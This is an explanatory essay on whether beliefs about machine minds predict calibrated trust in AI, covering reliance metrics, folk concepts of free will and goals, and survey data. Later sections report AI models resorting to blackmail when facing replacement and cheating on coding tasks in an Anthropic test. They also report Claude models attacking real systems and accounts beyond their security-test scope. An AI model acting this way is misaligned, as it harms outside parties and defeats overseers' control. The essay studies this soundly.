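# Do beliefs about machine minds predict how well people calibrate their trust in AI?

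## What it means to calibrate trust in AI

People calibrate their trust in an AI system well when they depend on it about as much as its performance warrants. Researchers have studied this for decades, first with autopilots and factory controllers and lately with chatbots. Much of the recent work looks at whether people change their answer to a question after seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a woman answers that Colombia has a larger population than Germany, and a chatbot's answer is Germany. She can keep her answer or change it, and she might keep it because she thinks the chatbot is only a machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people made a series of choices like this.

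Germany is the right answer, so she has made a mistake. It is much harder to establish whether her attitude to machines is a mistake, because the chatbot may be wrong on the next question, and the same reasoning will then lead her to keep a correct answer.

### Beliefs about machine minds

"Only a machine" expresses part of a lay theory, an ordinary person's working account of what a thing is and why it behaves as it does. People can have such a theory without ever having put it into words. The woman may mean that the chatbot does not understand the question, that it does not care whether she gets the answer right, or that it only repeats what someone put into it. These beliefs need not all affect her trust in the answer the same way. Someone else might even say "it is only a machine" as a reason to accept the answer, since a machine has no motive to lie about Germany.

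In psychology, mind perception means attributing mental capacities to an entity, whether or not it has them. Since a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, psychologists have usually sorted these capacities along two dimensions. Perceived agency is the belief that an entity can reason, plan and act; Colombatto and colleagues call it "intelligence". Perceived experience is the belief that an entity can feel. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* lists self-control and learning under agency, and feelings such as hunger, pain, regret and pride under experience.

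A person can rate a machine high on agency and low on experience without contradiction, and people's ratings roughly follow this pattern. Gray and colleagues' participants gave robots moderate agency and little experience, according to *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that this is because people build machines to compute and plan, so agency fits their idea of a machine, whereas they regard the ability to feel as distinctively human.

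Perceived autonomy is the belief that an entity sets its own goals and acts without being told to. It is narrower than perceived agency. A chess program plans many moves ahead but did not choose to play chess, so a person can credit it with a great deal of agency and no autonomy. The difference hardly matters for a question about populations, but it may matter a good deal to someone wondering whether AI is dangerous.

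### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, which researchers measure by watching what people do. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that tried to clear up confusion in the literature, where some researchers had treated trust as a belief or an intention and others as an act. The review borrowed from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust, as an attitude, comes after beliefs and before the intention to rely.

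This picture is useful for thinking about beliefs about machine minds because it shows many points at which a belief's effect can be lost. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Self-confidence can also intervene, since the woman may think highly of chatbots and still trust her own judgment about Colombia. People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it is the best option available.

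*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations, and found a correlation of 0.425. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so the two are related, but far too weakly for a questionnaire to replace observing what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

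The phrase "appropriate reliance" appears in the subtitle of Lee and See's review. Using terms from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See distinguished two kinds of failure, misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse was the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse was some paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See never defined appropriate reliance exactly, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, and later researchers' definitions do not always agree.

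Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, an idea they credit to Muir and to Lee and Moray. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. The term "calibration" now also covers behaviour, and it extends naturally to danger. In this broad sense, it is the fit between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable or dangerous the system is.

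Lee and See added two properties that people tend to forget. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the capability of different systems. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, as when a driver trusts a navigation app on motorways but ignores it in the old town. Someone can have the right amount of trust overall but lack both resolution and specificity.

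*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show that how often a person accepts an AI's recommendations does not determine how good her decisions are. An AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right. A person accepts seven of the ten, so her amount of reliance matches the AI's accuracy. If she accepts the seven right ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she accepts the three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, four are correct. If she cannot tell which are right and accepts seven at random, she can expect 58% correct, less than the 70% she would get by accepting all ten. A person can also reach 70% correct with this AI while accepting anywhere from 40% to 100% of its recommendations, so the score alone does not show how much she relied on it.

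### What to record when a person and an AI disagree

The amount people rely on AI is a poor guide to calibration, so researchers look at individual decisions. In Schemmer and colleagues' procedure, a person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations.

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four cases in which the AI's advice matches the person's first answer. If the woman says Colombia, the chatbot also says Colombia, and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the chatbot or on herself. An older way of counting, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 experiments, scores this as over-reliance because she agreed with wrong advice, even though her answer was already wrong before she saw it.

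That leaves the disagreements. On a two-option question exactly one party to a disagreement is right, and the four possible outcomes are these:

| | The person switches | The person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| The AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Over-reliance is therefore following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. From the table come two ratios:

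Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all disagreements in which the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all disagreements in which the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this, because some errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

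Each ratio is easy to misread on its own. A person who never changes an answer has a perfect score for self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a 2024 experiment, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. The result looks like an improvement on the first ratio and a deterioration on the second, but together the changes suggest that participants had simply become easier to persuade.

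### Being readier to switch and being better at judging advice

Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to the woman, and that she switches whenever the plausibility passes some threshold. Right advice will on average seem more plausible to her than wrong advice, though some wrong advice will seem more plausible than some right advice. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity, or her ability to tell right advice from wrong. The threshold is her criterion. If she lowers it, she will accept more right advice but also more wrong advice.

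Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to advice-taking, following an earlier proposal by Langer and colleagues. They call the share of right advice that a person accepts the hit rate, H, and the share of wrong advice the false-alarm rate, F. On two-option questions H is the same number as relative AI reliance, and F is one minus relative self-reliance. The standard formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, set out plainly, are:

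Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means the person tends to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, and a positive criterion means they tend to refuse it.

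In an invented example, a sceptic about machine minds accepts 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, while a believer accepts 75% and 57%. The sceptic's sensitivity is 0.25 − (−0.25), and the believer's is 0.67 − 0.18, both about 0.5. They tell right advice from wrong equally well and differ only in their criterion, which is 0 for the sceptic and about −0.4 for the believer.

Which of them does better depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. If p is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the share they get right is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). If the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the believer correctly switches in 60 of those 80 and correctly keeps their own answer in between 8 and 9 of the other 20, for a total of about 69. The next table shows the other cases, with two simpler characters for comparison.

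| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Sceptic | Believer | Someone who always switches | Someone who never switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 49% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 69% | 80% | 20% |

The believer trusts more in every row. This lowers the believer's score by about eleven points in the top row, barely changes it in the middle row, and raises it by nine points in the bottom row. Trusting more makes no difference to the score when the AI is right in about 53% of disagreements. So we can't conclude that someone who trusts more over-trusts without knowing how accurate the AI is compared with that person. If an AI is right on 90% of questions and a person on 70%, and their mistakes are independent, the AI will be right in about 79% of their disagreements. If the two accuracies are swapped, the figure is 21%. Colombatto and colleagues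 gave participants advice about as accurate as the participants' own answers, so their experiment is close to the middle row, where trusting more or less has very little effect on the score.

The believer in the bottom row accepts more than half of all the wrong advice but still relies on the AI too little, because the believer would have reached 80% by switching every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same tension in published research. People who work with an AI often do better than people alone and worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too rarely. But when researchers count the errors, they find that most come from accepting wrong advice, and they report over-reliance.

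Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into a loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and a loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. This approach seems right, because accepting wrong advice from a source that is usually right can be the best bet at the time, even if it is an error in hindsight. Their framework also accounts for the stakes. A pharmacist checking a dose may have good reason to set a stricter threshold for accepting advice than a quiz player.

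Real people mostly behave like the sceptic, or are more stubborn. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on topics from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so at these rates people ended up right in roughly 52% of them, compared with 62% if they had always switched.

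Experiments also show that people's readiness to accept an answer can change without their judgment improving. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles, some with no help and some with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups that saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present in a set of words, but neither their sensitivity nor their overall accuracy differed reliably from that of people working alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved a combined score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Such a score can rise merely because people accept more advice from an AI that is right more often than not.

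Schemmer and colleagues introduced their ratios in an experiment that asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. Without explanations, participants refused 72% of the wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise it. But the same participants also refused 70% of the right advice. Their sensitivity, calculated from these group averages, was about 0.04, which means they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. When the advice came with highlighted words as an explanation, participants accepted 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong advice, for a sensitivity of about 0.2, so the explanations may also have helped them a little to tell the two apart.

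### Danger and blame

Researchers can check people's answers to a question about populations against known figures, but they have no such figures for how dangerous AI is. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, no single event short of the catastrophe will settle whether they were too worried or too relaxed. Judging their calibration therefore requires another standard, such as the record of past forecasts or the spread of informed opinion. Their reliance on chatbots can't be that standard, because a more capable system may give better advice and also be able to do more harm. A person who follows its advice closely and fears it a good deal may be right to do both.

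Blame is even less like the quiz. When an AI system's error injures someone, people can be right or wrong about who controlled the system and who could have foreseen the harm. How much blame each party deserves, given those facts, is a moral question. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about moral advice, for which there may be no single correct answer. Perceived agency affects blame because people tend to hold an entity responsible to the extent that they think it can plan and control itself. But two people who blame an AI to different degrees may disagree about what the machine can do or about what makes anyone responsible. Only the first disagreement is a matter of calibration in the ordinary sense.

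### The argument from belief to error

People who worry about remarks like "it is only a machine" usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Many people believe that machines have no free will, no feelings and no real goals.
2. These beliefs shift how far they trust AI, how much they fear it, or whom they blame for harm.
3. The shift does not track the facts about how reliable or dangerous a system is, or about who could have prevented the harm.
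4. So the beliefs cause error.

Surveys can show how many people hold a belief about machine minds, but a correlation between that belief and trust is only weak evidence that the belief changes trust. Years of using chatbots, for example, may lead someone both to regard them as tools and to follow their advice. An experiment that changes the belief in one randomly chosen group but not in another gives better evidence. It also matters which belief a study measures. Colombatto and colleagues found that people took more advice from an AI the more agency they attributed to it, and somewhat less the more experience they attributed to it. A questionnaire that combines the two into one score for human-likeness could miss both relationships.

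The claim about tracking the facts matters most and is the easiest to skip. To support it, a study must measure whether the AI deserved people's trust, as well as what they believed and how much they trusted it. A study of beliefs and trust alone can show that believers trust AI more than sceptics do, but not which row of the table either group belongs in.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. An influence unrelated to the facts can still move a person closer to them. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets switched so seldom that any belief that made them switch more often, even a foolish one, could have improved their results. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that the same belief will help in some settings and do harm in others, and that the person who holds it cannot tell which. Showing that the belief leads to actual error also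 requires knowing how much people trusted the system to begin with and whether the belief raised or lowered that trust.

A true belief about machine minds can still lead to poorly calibrated trust. The chatbot may well have no feelings, but the woman would be wrong to conclude from this that it cannot know the population of Germany. Teaching her about machine consciousness would not correct this mistake. She would learn more from a tally of how often the chatbot had been right when they disagreed.

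## What people deny when they say a machine has no free will, feelings or goals

Someone who says that a machine has no free will may mean that people control it, that it could not have acted differently, or that it makes no conscious choices. Claims that it has no feelings or real goals are similarly ambiguous. Such a statement can be true in one sense and false in another, and people can go wrong by accepting it in the true sense and then drawing conclusions from the false one.

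### Free will

In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung (2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and concluded that ordinary people mainly use "free will" to mean the ability to choose in line with one's own goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people also think free will requires consciousness, a soul, or a universe in which the past does not fix the future.

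Whether people think a machine has free will seems to depend a good deal on whether they think others control it. The psychologists Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle had 197 people read about a character who broke various rules, according to Brown University (2014). The character was an ordinary human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. Participants generally thought that the cyborg had free will but no soul. The best predictors of attributing free will to a character were believing that it could choose intentionally and that it was free from others' control. In a second experiment, with 124 people, beliefs about the character's soul contributed only 7% to the prediction. So people who say that robots have no free will are more likely to mean that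 a robot can't really choose, or that somebody else controls it, than that it has no soul.

Being able to do otherwise is different from being free of others' control, since a person whom nobody controls might still have been bound to act as she did. Shepherd (2017), in *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, told 456 people about Mr Q, who struggles not to swear when he is angry. Some read that if the universe began again from the same starting point, everything would happen the same way. Others read that some things might go differently, which gave Mr Q open options. Shepherd also varied whether Mr Q's self-control was conscious and whether it worked. Agreement that he acted of his own free will averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale when he had open options and his self-control was conscious and successful, and 2.9 when all three were missing. Each factor had its own effect, and open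 options had the largest.

In this sense of free will, machines are not obviously different from people. A chess program will play the same move again if its position, settings and random numbers are the same, but if the past fixes the future, its human opponent would also repeat a move under identical conditions.

In an experiment by Shepherd, people attributed free will to humanoid machines described as conscious, but not to machines described as behaving identically without being conscious. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall report a follow-up with 278 students. Those who read about conscious robots attributed more free will to them, though the effect was barely statistically significant. They also attributed more emotions to these robots, including guilt and pride, but not better reasoning. The analysis suggested that the difference in emotions explained the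 difference in free will. Nahmias and colleagues propose that a free agent must be able to care how its choices turn out. If ordinary people agree, some of those who say a machine has no free will are inferring this from their belief that it has no feelings.

Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, explain such results differently. They argue that in ordinary use "conscious" has to do with being awake, aware and in control. Someone who reads that a robot is not conscious might therefore conclude that it does not control its actions. This explanation fits Nahmias and colleagues' experiment less well, because their story stated explicitly that the conscious robots felt pain, saw colours and had emotions.

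In their own study, described in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, Sytsma and Snater asked 886 people to imagine a copy of themselves. Some imagined an android running a computer simulation of their brain, and others imagined a physical copy built molecule by molecule. Agreement that the copy would have free will averaged 4.35 out of 7 for the android and 4.62 for the physical copy, which is not a reliable difference. The averages for feeling pain were further apart, at 4.25 and 4.88. People were thus mildly inclined to grant free will to a machine that was very like themselves.

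### Feelings

A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry to hear that" displays sympathy. People who say it has no feelings usually accept this, and mean that it doesn't feel sympathy. The emotions humans display can also differ from what they feel, since an actor can weep on cue and a grieving person can show nothing.

Recent research complicates this picture by describing internal states that function in some ways like emotions, whether or not the system feels them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. Researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and identified the pattern of internal activity that accompanied each one. They then artificially strengthened or weakened some of these patterns to see how the model's behaviour changed.

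In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In scenarios like this one, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and fell when they strengthened the one for calm. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, strengthening the desperation pattern also made it cheat more. Sometimes it cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion.

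Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything. A person who says that Claude never feels desperate may well be right, but something in Claude could still work the way desperation does.

### Goals

People's goals are usually things they want, and wanting is partly a feeling. A functional goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels a wish for it. One way to test for a functional goal is to put something in the system's way. A rock rolling downhill stops at the first wall, but if someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat keeps the heating on for longer and the room stays close to the set temperature.

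A system can have a functional goal without storing it the way a person remembers an intention. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) draws on an older account by Cohen and Levesque, who held that an agent must keep a goal until it achieves it or finds it impossible, and then drop it. The experiments suggested that language models keep to a goal by repeatedly inferring it from the text in their context, rather than by carrying it forward. Unlike a person's ambition, such a goal may last only as long as the text that implies it, but that text can be very long, and the model can do a great deal while the goal lasts.

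The table applies these distinctions to three machines. The AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running programs or visiting websites.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from outside control | None | People choose the game, and the program chooses the moves | People set the task, and the agent chooses many of the steps |
| Ability to do otherwise | None | It compares moves, but the same settings and random numbers give the same choice | It may act differently on each run, partly by chance |
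| Conscious choice, felt emotion, felt wanting | None | None | No good evidence, and no agreed test |
| Display of emotion | None | None | Frequent |
| Functional goal | The set temperature | Checkmate | Completing the task, and whatever steps lead there |

A thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent all have functional goals, so having one is neither remarkable nor alarming. The thermostat can pursue its goal only by switching the heating on or off. The chess program has many options, but all of them are legal chess moves. The agent can use anything it can access through its computer, including things that the person who set the task never thought of.

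### Whether people mean it literally

People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, though hardly any of them believe it. Saying that a machine wants or knows something, as a convenient way of speaking, is called as-if attribution. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory on this practice. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Nobody can follow all of a chess program's calculations during a game, but a player can predict that it will rescue its queen because it "wants" to keep her.

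*Goal Encoding in LLMs* explains Dennett's view that a system has goals and beliefs if attributing them to it lets us predict its actions reliably. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real representations inside a system and that they cause what it does. The chess program has goals by Dennett's standard, because the prediction works, but we would have to look inside it to know whether it meets Fodor's. Neither test requires feeling, so a person who says that a machine has no *real* goals because it feels nothing is using a stricter standard than both.

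What people say about a robot may not show what they believe about it. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri therefore holds that a person attributes a mental state to a robot only if she believes the robot has it. In 2025 he distinguished several views that ordinary people might hold. A realist believes that the robot has mental states, an eliminativist believes that it has none, and an agnostic has no settled belief. A reductionist thinks that something non-mental, such as a state of the program, makes it true to say that the robot wants something. A fictionalist thinks the robot wants things only in the sense that Donald Duck does. People can also assume that a robot has desires in order to predict what it will do. Datteri treats this as a decision about how to reason, which a person can make without believing that the robot has those desires.

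Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, including Datteri, tested a simpler version of this scheme in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (2026). They asked 66 people in Sweden which of three statements best matched their view: that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, that they lack genuine ones, or that the respondent didn't know. The question used "thoughts and intentions" because "mind" might have made people think of feelings as well. They then asked the same question about robots in principle, including future ones.

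| | Anti-realist | Agnostic | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's robots | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| Robots in principle | 52% | 30% | 18% |

Anti-realists mostly justified their view by saying that robots are programmed or lack biology or consciousness. Several allowed that a robot could simulate thinking. The few realists tended to say the answer depends on what one means by thinking.

Participants next considered 15 claims about minds, such as whether insects can think and whether thinking requires a nervous system. Then they answered the in-principle question about robots again. Of the 34 anti-realists, 31 gave the same answer, as did 19 of the 20 agnostics and 10 of the 12 realists. Thellman and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reporting beliefs rather than assumptions adopted for convenience, because beliefs tend to resist revision. But spending a few minutes on a questionnaire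 does little to challenge beliefs.

This was a pilot study with a small convenience sample whose median age was 27. It asked about thoughts and intentions together, so someone who thinks that robots have intentions of a sort but no thoughts had no obvious answer. It did not ask what people mean when they say that a robot "wants" something, which Stuart and Kneer tested more directly in their work on blame. Still, it shows that a quarter of the participants had no settled view of today's robots, and a yes-or-no question would have forced them to claim one.

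### Three inferences, and a test case

Beliefs about machine minds affect trust through what people infer from them. Four recent accidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, make it possible to check some of these inferences. Anthropic described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

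A model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real. Anthropic examined the fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less closely. The company was assessing its own products, though it also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

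A machine can lack free will and still do things nobody told it to do, although people often infer otherwise. A hurricane, for example, has no free will, and nobody tells it where to go. Instructions to an AI agent usually name a result and leave most of the steps open. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of much that researchers write about AI goals, but they accept that agents form goals nobody gave them. Their example is an agent that, when asked to solve a coding problem, downloads a software library on its own initiative.

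In the security tests, nobody told the models to attack real organisations, but the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits either. The models therefore broke no explicit rule on that point, and obeying instructions was not much of a safeguard.

People may find it hard to imagine a machine that goes beyond its instructions. In another experiment, Nahmias and colleagues described robots to students. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that the robots' makers had programmed in everything they needed. The two groups did not measurably differ in how much free will they attributed to the robots. One explanation the researchers offer is that people already think of robots as fully preprogrammed, and a few sentences are not enough to change that.

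The inference from feelings to trust has more steps. It assumes that bias and ill will come from feelings, so a machine without feelings has neither, and that whatever has neither deserves trust. Ill will may require feelings, but bias doesn't. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight is biased. The bias Anthropic found in Mythos 5 was closer to that of a person who doesn't want to stop. During the incident, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic then showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence, but did so less well in the middle of a task that depended on the answer.

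The last step also fails. The other fault Anthropic identified was recklessness, by which it meant a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It is unwise to ride with a reckless driver even if the driver bears nobody ill will.

A machine can work against someone without wanting anything, as a chess program does against its opponent for a whole game. Yet the most tempting of the three inferences is that a machine cannot work against us, because it has no real goals and only something with real goals could. This argument looks sound only if "real" changes meaning partway through. If real goals are felt wants, a machine may have none, but it doesn't need them to work against us. If real goals include functional ones, it is more plausible that a machine would need them, but false that it has none.

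Anthropic's follow-up experiments come close to the test of putting something in the system's way. The researchers returned to a point in the record of an incident, changed the evidence the model saw, and let it continue. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but made no meaningful difference to what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Both models were working towards the hidden information, but they differed in what would divert them from it.

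Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The goal that led to the harm was the one the testers had set, so this finding gives little support to people who imagine a dangerous AI as one that has secret goals.

### Over-reading

Some researchers think that talk of AI goals is a mistake, or at least goes far beyond the evidence. An AI is said to be "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people would not endorse. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were excited, close to their animals, and inclined to collect striking anecdotes. Then one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted everything that a chimpanzee called Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting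 Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was mostly a repeated request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in the AI work. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, but they often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another experiment, researchers told models to answer badly on purpose, then treated the bad answers as a warning about AI systems that hide their abilities. A simpler explanation is that models tend to follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the fictional scenarios used in the experiments. A model that wavers between two conflicting instructions sounds much more sinister when one of them is to shut down than when the choice is between two desserts.

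Some people compare a language model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to hurt anyone, or predict how he behaves at home. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more broadly that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or forms of agency that people sometimes attribute to them.

It is hard to tell what goals a language model has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals, whose basic drives are reasonably easy to guess. If we know that an animal wants food, we can work out from its movements where it believes the food is. With a language model we often know neither the goals nor the beliefs, and many combinations of the two would fit the same behaviour. This makes good behaviour hard to interpret too. *A Behavioural and Representational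 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful because helping serves that objective.

People who say that AI systems have no real goals are partly right if they mean that nobody has shown today's models to have lasting ambitions of their own. The security incidents support this, since Anthropic found neither goals beyond the task nor attempts at concealment. The objection is much weaker against functional goals. The systems and the damage in those incidents were real, even if a model mistook the systems for a simulation, so the evidence does not depend on a frightening cover story.

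Reading too much into a machine can also make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, in July 2026, called them closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, and the company assumed they believed it. In September, after the experiments with altered evidence, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

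## How many people hold these beliefs

On average, people credit AI systems with a fair amount of reasoning and much less feeling, and their views about goals fall somewhere in between. Many say they aren't sure, so the number who flatly deny that AI has a mind depends a good deal on whom researchers ask and how.

### Dividing up the mind

Most studies ask about many mental capacities separately, because a person who thinks machines have memories but feel no pain would not know how to answer a single question about whether machines have minds. Some studies then use factor analysis, which finds ratings that vary together and summarizes them with a few underlying dimensions. If people who rate a robot highly for hunger also rate it highly for pain, one score can represent both, but memory needs a separate score if its ratings follow a different pattern.

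The standard division into agency and experience comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In online surveys, 2,040 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity, such as feeling pain, and people judged which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it. Hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities formed the dimension of experience, which accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Self-control, memory, planning and four others formed agency, which accounted for 8%.

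Agency may look minor here because of the choice of characters. Ten of the 13 were living humans or animals, in which the abilities to plan and to feel mostly increase together. A list with more machines would probably have separated the two dimensions more. The distinction still mattered for some moral judgments. When participants judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22).

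In each of these surveys, people rated a single capacity, so the results show how they compare a robot with a frog, but not which capacities they think go together in a robot. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017), participants instead rated one being, or two in one of the studies, on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first of four studies, 405 Americans judged either a beetle or a robot. The fourth covered 21 beings, from a stapler to an adult human.

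All four studies produced three groups of capacities instead of two. Weisman and colleagues called them body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (guilt, pride, embarrassment) and mind (memory, sight, communication). Free will and "having desires" went with the body, guilt and love with the heart, and "working toward a goal" with the mind. So someone who denies a machine free will, feelings or goals may well grant it one of the others. The split between desires and goals is close to the distinction between felt wants and functional goals, and participants made it without any philosophical prompting.

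Weisman and colleagues suggest that free will was grouped with hunger because people took it to mean the ability to start moving without an outside cause, which animals have. The studies' design may also have contributed, because any capacity that people grant to beetles and deny to robots will tend to end up in the body group with hunger. "Doing computations", which people associate with robots, had a strong negative relationship with that group in the first three studies. The grouping suggests that people see free will as something living things have, but not that they see it as a bodily sensation.

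People outside the United States also seem to distinguish bodily sensation from thought. In *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, Weisman, Legare and colleagues asked 711 adults in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry or feel love. According to *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, the results are evidence that people in very different cultures make this distinction.

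### What people grant to AI and what they deny it

The most useful figures on how common these beliefs are come from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which uses samples matched to the US census. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the first two main waves, with 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023. In 2023 participants rated AI at 67 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 54 for being rational, but only 37 for experiencing emotions and 36.5 for having feelings. In a supplementary survey the same year, participants gave language models an average rating of 42 for the capacity to decide their own goals.

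An average of 37 could mean that nearly everyone has doubts, or that a third of people are convinced that AI has emotions and the rest deny it entirely. A question with fixed answers helps to distinguish these possibilities. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked whether any existing robots or AIs were sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. The most common answer was no, at 42%, while 39% were not sure and 19% said yes.

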